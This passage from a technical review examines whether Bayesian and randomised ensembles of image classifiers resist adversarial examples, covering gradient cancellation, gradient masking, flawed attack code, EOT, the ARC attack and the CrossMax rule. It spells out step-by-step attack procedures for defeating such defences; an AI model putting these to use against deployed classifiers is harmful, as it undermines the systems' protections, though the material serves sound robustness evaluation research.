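Carbone and colleagues argue that with unlimited data and very wide networks, each member's gradient points off the thin surface on which natural images lie, and an equally probable member has the opposite gradient. If the first member's output has the off-surface gradient $v$ at some image, we can construct the second by adding a function that is zero on the whole surface and has the gradient $-2v$ at that image. The sum has the same outputs on the surface but the gradient $-v$ at that image, and a wide enough network can represent it. Both networks fit the data equally well, so they have the same posterior probability if their prior probabilities are equal.

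Bortolussi and colleagues set out to prove the cancellation, which they describe as a conjecture in the earlier paper. Their first proof uses a flat prior, under which every off-surface slope from minus infinity to infinity is equally likely. As they acknowledge, this is not a true probability distribution, and strictly speaking the average of such slopes has no definite value. A later version of their paper uses Gaussian processes, the limit of infinitely wide Bayesian networks, and assumes that the surface is flat.

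The symmetry is easy to see when the data lie on a flat surface. Reflecting a network's function across the surface leaves its outputs on the data unchanged but reverses the part of its gradient that points off the surface. If the prior treats both sides of the surface alike, a function and its mirror image are equally plausible.

### From a zero gradient to a robust prediction

Saturation left distilled networks with almost no gradient, and they were still easy to fool. A gradient that vanishes through averaging can mislead in the same way. Suppose an ensemble has two members and two classes, and let $u$ be the distance the attacker has moved off the surface. Member A's margin for the correct class is $4+u-u^2$ and B's is $4-u-u^2$. At the original image ($u=0$), the slopes are 1 and −1, so the average gradient is zero. At $u=2$ the margins are 2 and −2, and the ensemble is exactly undecided.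 At $u=3$ they are −2 and −8, and both members are wrong. Averaging cancels the slopes at the original image but not the downward curvature that both margins share.

An attack that starts at the original image gets no direction from this ensemble, but one that starts at $u=0.5$ does, because A's margin is level there while B's is falling. PGD with a random start also gets a direction, since a random perturbation almost always moves the image off a thin surface. The theorem covers only points on the surface, so it applies to the fast gradient sign method, which computes one gradient at the original image, but not to PGD after a random start.

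If the margins were instead $4+u$ and $4-u$, the mean probability of the correct class would stay above a half at every distance. The members would be weak in opposite directions, and the protection would be real. The gradient at the original image is zero in both examples, so we can't use it to tell them apart.

It also matters which gradient vanishes. Write $L_m$ for member $m$'s cross-entropy. An attacker can average the gradients of the members' losses, or take the gradient of the loss of the averaged prediction:

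$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_m \nabla L_m \qquad\text{or}\qquad \sum_m w_m \nabla L_m$$

Here $w_m$ is member $m$'s share of the total probability that the members give the correct class. Carbone and colleagues define their attacks with the first expression. In the theorem's limit the members agree on the image, so every $w_m$ equals $1/M$ and the two expressions are equal. The members of a real ensemble disagree, so the expressions can differ. For example, if one of two members has loss gradient $g$ and gives the correct class a probability of 0.9, and the other has loss gradient $-g$ and gives it 0.5, the first expression is zero and the second is about $0.29g$.

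A real ensemble also has a limited number of members. The average of 250 independent gradients that cancel only on average is still about a sixteenth as large as a typical single gradient. PGD uses only the sign of this average, and for a fixed set of members that sign gives the correct direction for attacking the ensemble, however small the gradient. The sign is less useful if the defender draws new members for every prediction. Carbone and colleagues concede that a tiny gradient with a meaningful sign could still guide an attack, that no real network reaches the limit, and that they have no rigorous way to measure how close a network is to it.

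### The experiments behind the theorem

Carbone and colleagues trained fully connected networks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST with both methods. Individual members had sizeable gradients, but the average gradient shrank as they added members and settled near zero at about 100 members. They then attacked 500 images at a limit of 0.1, averaging each gradient over 250 members. For comparison, they randomly moved every pixel value up or down by 0.1.

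| Ensemble | Clean test accuracy (approximate) | Random noise | Fast gradient sign | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, HMC | 95% | 85.0% | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| MNIST, variational | 95% | 95.6% | 93.6% | 93.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST, HMC | 89% | 81.2% | 84.8% | 82.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST, variational | 92% | 74.4% | 83.4% | 91.6% |

In three of the four rows, random noise did more damage than either gradient attack. Carbone and colleagues took this as confirmation that the vanishing gradient makes such attacks ineffective, but it is also a classic sign of gradient masking. The HMC ensemble's true robust accuracy on the MNIST images can't be above 85.0%, regardless of its accuracy under PGD.

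They also trained more than a thousand networks of different sizes. More accurate HMC ensembles resisted the fast gradient sign method better, whereas more accurate ordinary networks resisted it less. This fits the theorem, but the test used only the one attack that the theorem clearly covers, so gradient masking alone could produce the same pattern.

Bortolussi and colleagues tested ordinary and Bayesian ensembles against PGD on 1,000 MNIST images. The attack reduced accuracy to 1.45% for a single network and 0.3% for an ensemble that averaged 100 networks with different starting weights, while a variational Bayesian ensemble kept 89.8%. They concluded that simply averaging networks is not enough for robustness. If they are right, the theorem can't explain why ordinary mean-probability ensembles survive attacks.

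The later version of the paper reports weaker protection. On MNIST, at a limit of 0.1, accuracy under PGD was 86.4% for HMC, 50.8% for variational inference and 33.4% for an ordinary network. Under the Carlini-Wagner attack, it was 85.9%, 51.2% and 35.8%. HMC still has a large advantage in these results, but variational inference has lost most of the robustness that the first paper reported.

### Searching without the gradient

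If adversarial examples exist but the gradient doesn't lead to them, a search that doesn't use the gradient should find some. Yuan, Wicker and Laurenti (2020) tried such a search in *Gradient-Free Adversarial Attacks for Bayesian Neural Networks*. Wicker and Laurenti had also worked on the theorem.

Their most effective method was a genetic algorithm. It starts with a set of random perturbations within the limit and scores each by how much it raises the ensemble's loss. It then draws random pairs and keeps the higher-scoring perturbation from each. The algorithm combines the perturbations it kept, alters some of the results at random and repeats the process.

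On MNIST, with perturbations limited to 0.1, PGD left the HMC ensembles about 95% accurate. The genetic algorithm was up to 40% more effective than PGD there, and up to 30% more effective on Fashion-MNIST with a limit of 0.05. PGD took only five steps, so part of the gap may come from stopping it too early. Even so, many of the images on which PGD failed had adversarial examples nearby. Yuan and colleagues still found the HMC ensembles considerably more robust than ordinary networks usually are.

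PGD became more effective as the approximation to the posterior became cruder. Against the method closest to ordinary training, it reduced accuracy on MNIST to about 10%, which is no better than guessing. This supports the idea that gradients cancel in good approximations, but it also means that gradient attacks are the least reliable measure of robustness where the theorem applies best.

To address the concern about gradient-free attacks, Bortolussi and colleagues tested Bayesian ensembles against one called ZOO, which estimates the gradient from how the loss changes when the input changes slightly. The ensembles resisted ZOO much better than ordinary networks did. However, ZOO estimates the same average gradient that is supposed to vanish, so it can fail for the same reason as PGD. Yuan and colleagues had already found that ZOO did about as well as PGD against HMC ensembles. They had considerably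 more success with a surrogate, an ordinary network trained to imitate the ensemble's probabilities. They attacked the surrogate and then used the resulting inputs against the ensemble.

### Errors in the original attacks

Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Bayes*, examined the code behind several claims that Bayesian networks are robust. In the code of Carbone, Bortolussi and their colleagues they found three problems:

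- The attack averaged the gradients of the members' losses instead of differentiating the loss of the averaged prediction. For a convex loss such as cross-entropy, Feng and colleagues consider this the weaker attack.
- The logits were so large that numerical overflow made the gradient zero for a large share of the images.
- The code applied softmax twice, the mistake that Bai and colleagues warned against. With ten classes, a second softmax turns a probability of 1 into 0.23 and a probability of 0 into 0.085, so the loss can vary only between 1.46 and 2.46.

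They corrected the loss, divided the logits by 100 while computing the attack, and tested the resulting images on the original ensembles.

| MNIST ensemble | Fast gradient sign, reported | Fast gradient sign, corrected | PGD, reported | PGD, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 96.0% | 11.62% | 97.0% | 2.19% |
| Variational | 93.6% | 51.45% | 93.8% | 0.07% |

The table exaggerates the effect of the corrections because the reported figures use a limit of 0.1 and the corrected ones use 0.3, where ordinary MNIST networks also fail almost completely. The table shows that these ensembles are not robust at 0.3, the usual limit for MNIST, but not how many of the original images would have survived a corrected attack at 0.1.

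Feng and colleagues also trained their own ensembles and attacked them with 40 steps of PGD, computing each gradient from ten members. One of their ensemble methods, dropout, creates members by switching off random parts of a single network.

| Data and limit | HMC | Variational | Dropout | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 0.57% | 0.64% | 0.52% | 1.10% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.1 | 6.73% | 5.50% | 5.37% | 8.02% |
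| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | not tested | 5.25% | 4.23% | 4.74% |

The Fashion-MNIST row allows a fairer comparison with the original claim. Carbone and colleagues reported 82.6% for HMC under PGD at the same limit of 0.1, but their networks were fully connected and had about 1.8 million weights. Those networks are closer to the very wide ones in the theorem than the convolutional networks that Feng and colleagues used for HMC, which had about 100,000 weights.

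At smaller limits, Feng and colleagues found that robustness varied widely with the random seed and training settings, and that Bayesian networks had no marked advantage. They dispute that the theorem explains anything seen in practice, but not the theorem itself. The later figure of 86.4% for HMC on MNIST remains the best evidence against their view. To settle the question, someone would have to run a corrected attack and a genetic search on the same wide HMC ensembles at a limit of 0.1.

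A defender might still use the members' disagreement to detect attacks. If off-surface gradients cancel only on average, the members should disagree about images that have left the surface, and the ensemble could reject those images as uncertain. Feng and colleagues tested this on equal numbers of clean and attacked images. They rejected the most uncertain images first and averaged the accuracy on the remaining images over all rejection rates. A perfect detector would score 87.5% and random rejection about 50%.

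The attack used 40 steps to cause an error and another 40 to lower the ensemble's uncertainty. At detecting attacked images on MNIST, HMC scored 60% and the other three Bayesian methods scored between 18% and 27%. On Fashion-MNIST, HMC scored 41%. Disagreement between members was therefore at best a weak warning, and most of the ensembles were more uncertain about clean images than about attacked ones.

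### The dispute over Adv-BNN

A Bayesian ensemble can also be trained on adversarial examples. *Adv-BNN* (2018) did this with a network whose weights are random, and reported a significant improvement over ordinary adversarial training. Its attack drew one random set of weights at each step, so each gradient came from a single member, although the prediction averaged many.

Zimmermann (*Comment on Adv-BNN*, 2019) averaged the gradient over many draws before each attack step. The test used the published network for STL-10, a set of colour photographs in ten classes, with 40 ensemble members per prediction and 150 attack steps.

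| Network | Clean accuracy | Limit 0.035, one draw | Limit 0.035, averaged | Limit 0.07, one draw | Limit 0.07, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, adversarially trained | 53.9% | 30.6% | – | 10.8% | – |
| Adv-BNN | 59.9% | 37.6% | 30.3% | 21.1% | 8.6% |
| Adv-BNN, retrained with the averaged attack | 53.2% | 38.2% | 31.2% | 31.2% | 13.4% |

The ordinary network has no random weights, so there is nothing to average. Under the averaged attack, Adv-BNN lost its whole advantage at the smaller perturbation limit and was less robust than the ordinary network at the larger one. Zimmermann had first tuned the ordinary network's training, which made it more robust than the baseline in the original paper.

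Retraining with the stronger attack put the Bayesian network slightly ahead again, but Zimmermann acknowledges that the training settings may explain the difference. The comparison covers only one dataset because problems in the published code prevented tests on the other two. Zimmermann's attack also averaged the gradients of separate losses, which Feng and colleagues consider the weaker choice, so the true figures for both Bayesian networks could be even lower.

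### Attacks and defences since 2025

More recent attacks target the averaged prediction directly. Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, give the attacker a choice of goals, such as moving the mean prediction to a chosen value or making the ensemble's whole output match a chosen distribution. For the second goal, the gradient for a single class $y$ is

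$$-\frac{\mathbb{E}_w\left[\nabla_x\, p_y(x,w)\right]}{\mathbb{E}_w\left[p_y(x,w)\right]}$$

where $\mathbb{E}_w$ is the average over the posterior. This is the gradient of the averaged prediction's loss, the quantity missing from the earlier attacks. Estimating it from a few members gives a biased answer, because a ratio of two sample averages doesn't average out to the true ratio. Arce and colleagues remove the bias by combining estimates from samples of different sizes.

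Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness*, take it as established that Bayesian networks aren't robust by default, citing Feng and colleagues, and build a defence into the training. They replace each training image $x_i$ with a probability distribution over attacked versions $x'_i$, which expresses uncertainty about what the attacker will do. The posterior becomes

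$$p(w \mid D) \propto p(w)\prod_i \mathbb{E}_{x'_i \mid x_i, w}\left[p(y_i \mid x'_i, w)\right]$$

Ordinary adversarial training is the special case with one attack per image and one setting of the weights. After training, the ensemble averages its members' predictions in the usual way, so any added robustness must come from the attacked images.

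## Does noise at prediction time protect an ensemble?

Noise at prediction time makes an ensemble harder to attack, but mostly because simple attacks handle randomness badly. Attackers who average over the noise, or tailor the attack to how the ensemble randomizes, have removed most of the apparent protection. A modest benefit can remain if the members are already robust.

### One draw for the attack, another for the prediction

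A randomised classifier draws something at random each time it runs, such as noise added to the image, a set of weights, or the ensemble member used for the prediction. The attacker computes a gradient from one set of draws, and the classifier then labels the altered image using another set. Däubener and Fischer worked out when such an attack fails.

Suppose the classifier's scores change linearly with the image, and let $\delta$ be the perturbation computed from the attacker's draws. For the draws used in the prediction, let $m_c$ be the lead of the correct class over a wrong class $c$ on the original image. Let $g_c$ be the gradient that points in the direction in which this lead shrinks fastest, and $\alpha_c$ the angle between $g_c$ and $\delta$. The attack fails exactly when every wrong class with $\cos\alpha_c > 0$ satisfies

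$$\frac{m_c}{\|g_c\|\cos\alpha_c} > \|\delta\|$$

The left side is the distance to the decision boundary in the direction of the attack. With a lead of 2 and a gradient of length 4, that distance is 0.5 if the attack points along the gradient, 1.0 if it is 60° off, and 2.9 if it is 80° off. At 90° or more, no perturbation in that direction can make class $c$ win. For scores with limited curvature, Däubener and Fischer prove a similar condition that guarantees the attack fails, but an attack may also fail without meeting it.

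A large lead and a small gradient also protect a deterministic classifier. The angle between the attack and the prediction's gradient matters more for a randomised classifier, because the attacker can't know which draws the prediction will use. The attacker can average over more draws to reduce the random part of their gradient. Suppose each prediction uses one draw, and the random part of a single-draw gradient is three times as long as the average gradient. In a space with thousands of dimensions, independent random parts are almost perpendicular, so an attack computed from one draw is about 84° from the prediction's gradient. With 100 draws the angle falls to about 72°, and further draws hardly reduce it.

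Däubener and Fischer conclude that an attacker can reduce the effect of randomness but never fully cancel it. But the remaining angle makes the protection look stronger than it is. In this example, the gradient of a single draw is about 3.2 times as long as the average gradient, which exactly makes up for the angle. With unlimited draws, the attack reduces the correct class's lead as fast, on average, as it would if the classifier always used the average of all its draws, so the noise only scatters individual predictions around that average.

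Their experiments fit this account. They computed single-step attacks from 100 draws and varied the number of draws behind each prediction from 1 to 100. Accuracy under attack went from 35.8% to 36.5% for a Bayesian network on Fashion-MNIST, and from 47.2% to 47.0% for a CIFAR-10 network with random parts switched off. Increasing the number of draws used to compute the attacks did make them more effective.

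### Expectation over transformation

The standard way to attack a randomised model is expectation over transformation (EOT). Athalye and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the distribution of the random settings but not which ones the defence will draw.

1. Draw $k$ random settings from the defence's own distribution.
2. Run the current image through the classifier once with each setting.
3. Compute the gradient for each run.
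4. Average the $k$ gradients.
5. Move the image one step along the average, pull it back within the limit, and start again with new draws.

If $t$ is a random transformation of the image and $f$ the classifier's output, the method relies on the identity

$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_t\left[f(t(x))\right] = \mathbb{E}_t\left[\nabla_x f(t(x))\right]$$

The identity holds for any quantity being averaged. If the defence averages its outputs before deciding, the attacker should also average the outputs, then differentiate the loss of that average. Averaging the gradients of separate cross-entropy losses attacks a different quantity, and this mistake weakened several attacks on Bayesian ensembles.

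An attack can overcome noise at prediction time by averaging over a few random draws. *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) tested random image transformations as a defence for a network that labels every pixel of a photograph. The transformations greatly weakened the strongest attack in the study, but gave no extra robustness once the attack averaged over ten draws per step. Athalye and colleagues reduced two published randomised defences to 0% accuracy at a perturbation limit of 0.031. One defence switched off random activations inside a CIFAR-10 network, and the other randomly transformed ImageNet photographs before classifying them.

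### Fifty networks with noisy logits

Liang and Samavi built their noisy ensemble specifically to stop the Carlini-Wagner attack. They trained 50 networks at softmax temperatures from 10 to 500 in steps of 10, as in defensive distillation. They expected an adversarial example made for one network to fail on others, because training at different temperatures gives different weights. They added noise to each image with a standard deviation of 0.5 for MNIST and 0.03 for CIFAR-10.

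An attacker who has the weights can run the networks without the noise and get the true logits. The average of the logits over many noisy copies of an image may be an even better target, because the networks classify noisy images at prediction time.

In the first test, Liang and Samavi ran the Carlini-Wagner attack on each network separately and showed the resulting images to the whole ensemble. They used 15 original images and nine target classes per image, which gave 6,750 adversarial examples. In the other tests they took the two or three smallest perturbations found for an image and added them together. These are the ensemble's accuracies:

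| Examples made for | CIFAR-10, no noise | CIFAR-10, noise | MNIST, no noise | MNIST, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One member | 89.3% | 88.0% | 90.5% | 86.0% |
| Two members, added together | 85.9% | 87.0% | 66.3% | 94.1% |
| Three members, added together | 88.9% | 88.3% | 22.2% | 72.2% |

On CIFAR-10 the noise made almost no difference. Against examples made for one member, it slightly lowered accuracy on both datasets.

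The large gain on MNIST came partly from weaker attacks. Liang and Samavi made separate adversarial examples for the noisy networks. Judging by their figures for the three-member test, the perturbations averaged about 16% of the original image's length for the noisy ensemble and 27% for the ensemble without noise. One possible reason is that an attack looking for the smallest successful perturbation will sometimes accept one that worked only because of a lucky draw of the noise. Choosing the smallest perturbations from 50 networks would favour these cases.

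None of these tests optimises a perturbation against the whole ensemble. Carlini-Wagner examples tend to lie just beyond one network's decision boundary, so they often fail on others. Adding three such perturbations together uses no information from the other 47 networks. A joint attack would sum the networks' margin losses, average over the noise, and test each candidate perturbation on the ensemble's vote.

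Liang and Samavi also let the ensemble abstain when the vote was too close. If all 50 votes went to two classes, a 33–17 split would pass their test but 32–18 would not. In the three-member MNIST test, abstaining raised accuracy on the accepted images to 83.5%. That corresponds to 101 correct out of 121, so the ensemble abstained on about a third of the 180 images.

Yazdani, Karimi and Samavi (2023), in *DENL*, tried to improve the defence by making the members more diverse. They used ten networks with slightly different architectures and trained them in two stages. The first stage trains each network separately at its own temperature. The second trains them together to minimise

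$$-\left(R_{TL} - 0.4\,R_{LL}\right)$$

where $R_{TL}$ is the average correlation between the members' outputs and the true labels, and $R_{LL}$ is the average correlation between the outputs of different members. The loss therefore rewards members for being right and penalises them for resembling each other.

On CIFAR-10, the finished ensemble with noise correctly classified 98.3% of the adversarial examples made against one member and 97.5% of those made against two. These figures exceed its clean accuracy of 81.0% because Yazdani and colleagues attacked only images that the ensemble had already classified correctly. On MNIST, noise lowered accuracy on examples made against one member from 91.5% to 83.0%, but raised it on examples made against two from 34.1% to 86.7%. The attacks were the same two types as before, so the true robustness of both ensembles remains unknown.

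### A random ensemble that defeated AutoAttack

Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024), in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, built an ensemble that looks extremely robust under standard tests but is easy to break. The resistance surprised them, and they reported it as a warning about automatic evaluation.

In one study, a small image-denoising network, the front end, was placed before an ordinary classifier. The classifier was frozen, and only the front end was trained on adversarial examples, for at most one pass through the data and with a learning rate of only around $10^{-6}$. The front end returned almost the same image it received, so accuracy on clean images hardly changed. But the gradient through the combined model became nearly useless to an attacker.

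The attack fails even though the front end is fully differentiable and has a skip connection that passes the image directly to its output, which normally helps gradients flow. Boytsov and colleagues found no infinite or undefined gradients, and only 10% to 30% of the gradient entries were smaller than 0.01, so saturation doesn't explain the failure. The gradients were large enough but pointed in directions that didn't help the attack.

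The random ensemble has three such models and picks one at random for every prediction and every gradient. The table gives accuracies on 500 CIFAR-10 images at a limit of 8/255, with ResNet-18, a common architecture. The finite-difference attack estimates the gradient by changing the image slightly and comparing the losses. The last row is an adaptive attack, which ignores the front end and runs PGD with the classifier's gradient.

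| Attack | One network | Random choice of three | One network with front end | Random choice of three with front ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0% | 2% | 88% | 89% |
| Square Attack | 1% | 76% | 1% | 74% |
| Finite differences | 3% | 66% | 5% | 64% |
| PGD, ignoring the front end | – | – | 0% | 3% |

The front end stops PGD, and random choice stops the attacks that use only the model's outputs. Neither defense stops both kinds of attack alone, but the combination resists both.

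Black-box attacks usually expose gradient masking because they don't use the gradient, but they do compare outputs from different queries. Choosing an ensemble member at random for each query makes that comparison unreliable. Square Attack changes a random patch of the image and keeps the change if it brings the model closer to an error. If one member produces the output before the change and another produces the output after it, the difference may have nothing to do with the patch. A single unusually favourable output can also make the attack reject later changes that help.

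Random choice also hampers finite-difference attacks, which compare the losses of two nearly identical images. With three equally likely members, two queries reach different members two-thirds of the time. If the random error is 100 times as large as the true change in loss, the attacker needs about 10,000 repetitions for every group of pixels to reduce the error to the size of that change. *Thwarting finite difference adversarial attacks with output randomization* (2019) proposes randomizing the outputs to defend against these attacks. An attacker who has the code can avoid the problem by running all three members on every query.

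Random choice didn't always have this effect. On ImageNet, Square Attack reduced accuracy to 2% for both a single ordinary ResNet-18 and a random choice among three. We would expect this if the three members were nearly identical, since choosing among them would then add little randomness.

Boytsov and colleagues got their most striking result by starting from classifiers that had already been through adversarial training at a small limit of 2/255:

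| Attack on CIFAR-10, limit 8/255 | One model with front end | Random choice of three |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.2% | 94.4% |
| AutoAttack's gradient attacks | 92.4% | 92.4% |
| Square Attack added | 41.0% | 90.8% |
| Examples made for the classifier without its front end | 15.2% | 18.2% |

The best RobustBench model in the comparison scored 71.1%, so 90.8% would have been a large advance. The last attack needed no new algorithm, because it ran AutoAttack's gradient method on the classifier without its front end and then gave the resulting images to the full model.

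The tests on the random ensemble did include EOT. EOT averages out the random error in a gradient, but it can't correct a misleading direction that all three members share. When the members' gradients are sound, EOT works well. Boytsov and colleagues also built a random ensemble from three adversarially trained networks with different architectures and no front ends. Plain PGD left it with 64% accuracy, although the members averaged only 30% when attacked separately. AutoAttack with EOT reduced the ensemble's accuracy to 29%.

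Someone using AutoAttack might miss the danger. When the software detects a randomised model, it prints a warning and suggests a version for such models, which averages 20 gradients per step but leaves out Square Attack. RobustBench doesn't accept randomised models.

### When averaging the gradients is the wrong attack

EOT can also fail with accurate gradients when a randomised ensemble answers with the prediction of one randomly chosen member. The attacker's success rate is then the probability that the chosen member is wrong, so fooling half the members helps the attacker even if the average output stays correct.

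Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, argued from game theory that a randomised classifier can outperform any deterministic one. They reported 55% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a PGD attack adapted to the randomness, compared with 42% for adversarial training. Their ensemble has two networks, one trained adversarially and the other trained on the adversarial examples that fool the first. The attack followed the gradient of the average loss, which can be computed exactly for two networks, so sampling error wasn't the problem with this attack.

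The earlier picture with two pixels shows what can go wrong. Suppose member A's margin starts at 1 and falls by 1 for each unit the image moves east, and member B's does the same for each unit north. A member errs once its margin reaches zero. Suppose also that the attacker can move the image at most 1.2 units in a straight line.

| Move of 1.2 units | Margins of A and B | Average cross-entropy | Predictions that are wrong |
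|---|---|---|---|
| North-east | 0.15 and 0.15 | 0.62 | None |
| East | −0.2 and 1 | 0.56 | Half |

The move with the highest average loss fools neither member, while a move with a lower average loss fools A. A perfect optimiser would therefore make the ensemble look completely robust on this image, although an attacker can make half its predictions wrong. An ensemble that averaged the two members' probabilities would classify the image correctly after either move, so choosing a member at random makes this pair less robust.

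*Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* proves that following the average loss can miss adversarial examples even when all members are linear. Each PGD step is equivalent to a step against a single imaginary classifier whose weights mix those of the members, and the ensemble may contain no such classifier. The paper proposes another attack, ARC, which goes through the members one at a time:

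1. Start with the member that the defence chooses most often.
2. Approximate this member as linear near the current image, and find the shortest way across its decision boundary.
3. Push the perturbation far enough in that direction to fool the member, if the step size allows, and scale the result to the permitted length.
4. Keep the change only if it doesn't increase the expected accuracy of the whole ensemble.
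5. Continue with the next member, and repeat the whole cycle from the new image.

If every member of the ensemble is a two-class linear classifier that labels the unperturbed input correctly, ARC provably finds an adversarial perturbation whenever one exists. Neural networks are only approximately linear near an image, so the guarantee doesn't extend to them.

In practice, ARC was still a much stronger attack than PGD. A two-member ensemble trained by Pinot's method had 61.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD on the average loss, but 40.7% under ARC. The adversarially trained member alone scored 45.7%, so adding the second network weakened the defence. The same happened with all five architectures tested. Giving PGD ten random starts and keeping the result with the highest average loss raised the measured accuracy slightly, to 63.0%, consistent with the two-pixel example. Choosing randomly among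 three DVERGE members gave 43.4% accuracy under PGD and 14.9% under ARC.

### Repeated attempts and fixed draws

Randomness can also help the attacker directly. If an altered image fools the classifier on 10% of draws, an attacker who submits it 20 times has an 88% chance of at least one success. A deterministic majority vote over many draws would classify it correctly every time. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) argues that defences against white-box attackers should avoid randomness when possible. It reports that removing randomness makes a defence easier to evaluate and doesn't weaken a truly robust one.

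*Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) describes a general way to do this. The defender draws $t$ random settings once, before anyone uses the classifier, and then answers every query with the majority vote of the $t$ resulting predictions. The paper shows that this can retain the performance of the original randomised classifier. The evaluator now queries a fixed function, so two outputs differ only if the image has changed. Using this method on the ensemble of Boytsov and colleagues might allow Square Attack to expose the masking again.

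### How much random choice can add

Random choice can increase robustness if the members have the right weaknesses. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, give an exact condition for two members. Let $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$ be the shares of images on which an attacker can make each member err. Let $q$ be the share on which the attacker can fool either member but no single perturbation fools both. Choosing at random beats the better member exactly when

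$$q > |\eta_1 - \eta_2|$$

The best rule is then to choose each member half the time, which gives the attacker a success rate of $(\eta_1+\eta_2-q)/2$. If an attacker can fool each member on 50% of images and $q$ is 10%, choosing at random lowers the success rate to 45%, because the attacker can fool only one member at a time on that 10% of images.

Pinot's ensemble had little chance of meeting this condition. Its second network had no robustness, so $\eta_2$ was 1, and $\eta_1$ was about 0.54 in the ARC tests. To meet the condition, $q$ had to exceed 0.46, so more than five-sixths of the images on which the first network was vulnerable had to have no joint adversarial example. Pinot's method also chose the first network about 90% of the time, but Dbouk and Shanbhag prove that such an uneven mixture is never the only best choice for a two-member ensemble.

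They then designed a training method, BARRE, to meet the condition. It adds members one at a time. Each new member starts with the weights of the previous one and trains on adversarial examples made against the whole random ensemble, including itself. They measured robust accuracy with ARC, on CIFAR-10 at a limit of 8/255:

| Architecture | One adversarially trained network | Random choice among separately trained members | BARRE |
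|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, five members | 42.0% | 45.8% | 47.4% |
| MobileNetV1, five members | 46.2% | 49.6% | 49.9% |
| ResNet-18, four members | 48.7% | 51.4% | 52.1% |

Every member of these ensembles went through adversarial training, and most of the gain appeared without BARRE's special procedure. The gain is also far below the theoretical limit. If an attacker can fool each of five members on 58% of images, choosing a member at random could at best reduce the attacker's success rate to 11.6%, but BARRE reduced it only to about 53%. The members evidently still share most of their adversarial examples.

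The practical advantage is speed, because each prediction runs only one member. With four ResNet-18 members, BARRE scored 52.1%, about the same as the 52.2% scored by a deterministic ensemble trained with a leading boosting method, which needed four times as much computation per prediction.

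## A disputed case: Ensemble Everything Everywhere

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) introduced a defence that adds noise at prediction time, uses the layers of a single network as ensemble members, and combines them with an unusual rule. The paper reported that the defence rivalled the best adversarially trained models without adversarial training. An adaptive attack later removed most of the robustness of a smaller version, though the first report of that attack contained an error that made the defence look even weaker than it was.

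### Copies of the image, classifiers on every layer

The defence first makes four copies of a 32×32 CIFAR image, at 32×32, 16×16, 8×8 and 4×4 pixels. It shifts each copy by up to three pixels, adds random noise, and slightly changes the contrast and colour. It then enlarges the small copies to full size and stacks all four, so the classifier receives 12 colour channels instead of three. Fort and Lakshminarayanan took the idea from human vision, in which the eye constantly makes small movements and sees much of a scene blurred.

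"Ensemble Everything Everywhere" took networks already trained on ImageNet and trained them on the stacked copies for a few passes through the data. The learning rate had to be low, because higher rates also gave good clean accuracy but little robustness. Robust accuracy peaked early in training and then fell. Boytsov and colleagues also trained their gradient-masking front end briefly at a very low learning rate. This similarity is a reason to check whether the defence masks gradients too, though it doesn't prove that it does.

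The members of the ensemble are simple linear classifiers, one attached to each layer of the network. When Fort and Lakshminarayanan attacked the network's final output, the classifiers at most of the earlier layers still predicted the original class. When they attacked one layer at a time, fooling an early layer had little effect on middle and late ones, and vice versa. These experiments measure transfer between members, so they don't rule out a successful attack on all members at once.

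### The CrossMax rule

To stop one extreme member from deciding the result, as it can in an average of logits, Fort and Lakshminarayanan borrowed an idea from auctions in which the winner pays the second-highest bid. Their rule, CrossMax, works as follows:

1. From each member's logits, subtract that member's highest logit. Its favourite class now scores 0.
2. From each class's scores, subtract the highest score that any member gives that class.
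3. For each class, take the median score across members. When the members are layers of one network, take the second- or third-highest score instead, because early layers are less accurate.
4. Predict the class with the highest result.

Suppose the image is a cat, and an attacker has pushed member C strongly towards "dog". The scores are in the order cat, dog, frog.

| | Logits | After step 1 | After step 2 |
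|---|---|---|---|
| Member A | 5, 2, 0 | 0, −3, −5 | 0, −3, −2 |
| Member B | 4, 3, 1 | 0, −1, −3 | 0, −1, 0 |
| Member C | 0, 12, 1 | −12, 0, −11 | −12, 0, −8 |
| Combined | Mean: 3.0, 5.7, 0.7 (dog) | – | Median: 0, −1, −2 (cat) |

Averaging the logits gives "dog", while CrossMax gives "cat". Averaging probabilities would also give "cat", by 0.55 to 0.44. But CrossMax combines logits, so there is no softmax inside each member to saturate. Any gradient masking must come mainly from the CrossMax rule and the noise.

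A second example shows how the rule can mislead an attack. Suppose all three members are right, with margins for "cat" over "dog" of 3, 1 and 2, and ignore "frog". After step 1, every member gives "cat" a score of 0, and the scores for "dog" are −3, −1 and −2. Step 2 raises these to −2, 0 and −1. The median for "dog" is −1, so "cat" leads by 1, which is the middle margin minus the smallest.

If the attack now lowers all three margins by 0.9, the lead is still 1. The attack has almost fooled member B, but the loss hasn't changed. Following the gradient lowers C's margin and raises B's, even though B is the member closest to a mistake. A perturbation that lowers both margins equally doesn't change the loss. Once B is wrong, the lead equals the middle margin and begins to reflect the attack's progress. The median also depends on only one or two members at a time, and which members it depends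 on can change abruptly as the image changes.

In *Evaluate-CrossMax-Ensemble*, Keller Jordan tested the CrossMax combining rule on its own, using ten ordinary networks without the noisy copies. The CrossMax ensemble was 77.8% accurate on images made by running PGD against it. An ensemble with the standard combining rule was 78.4% accurate on the same images, so the attack had found few useful perturbations for either. When Jordan then ran PGD against the standard ensemble, the new images reduced its accuracy to 2.4% and the CrossMax ensemble's to 2.2%. For these networks, almost all the robustness that CrossMax seemed to add was gradient masking.

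### The evidence for the defence

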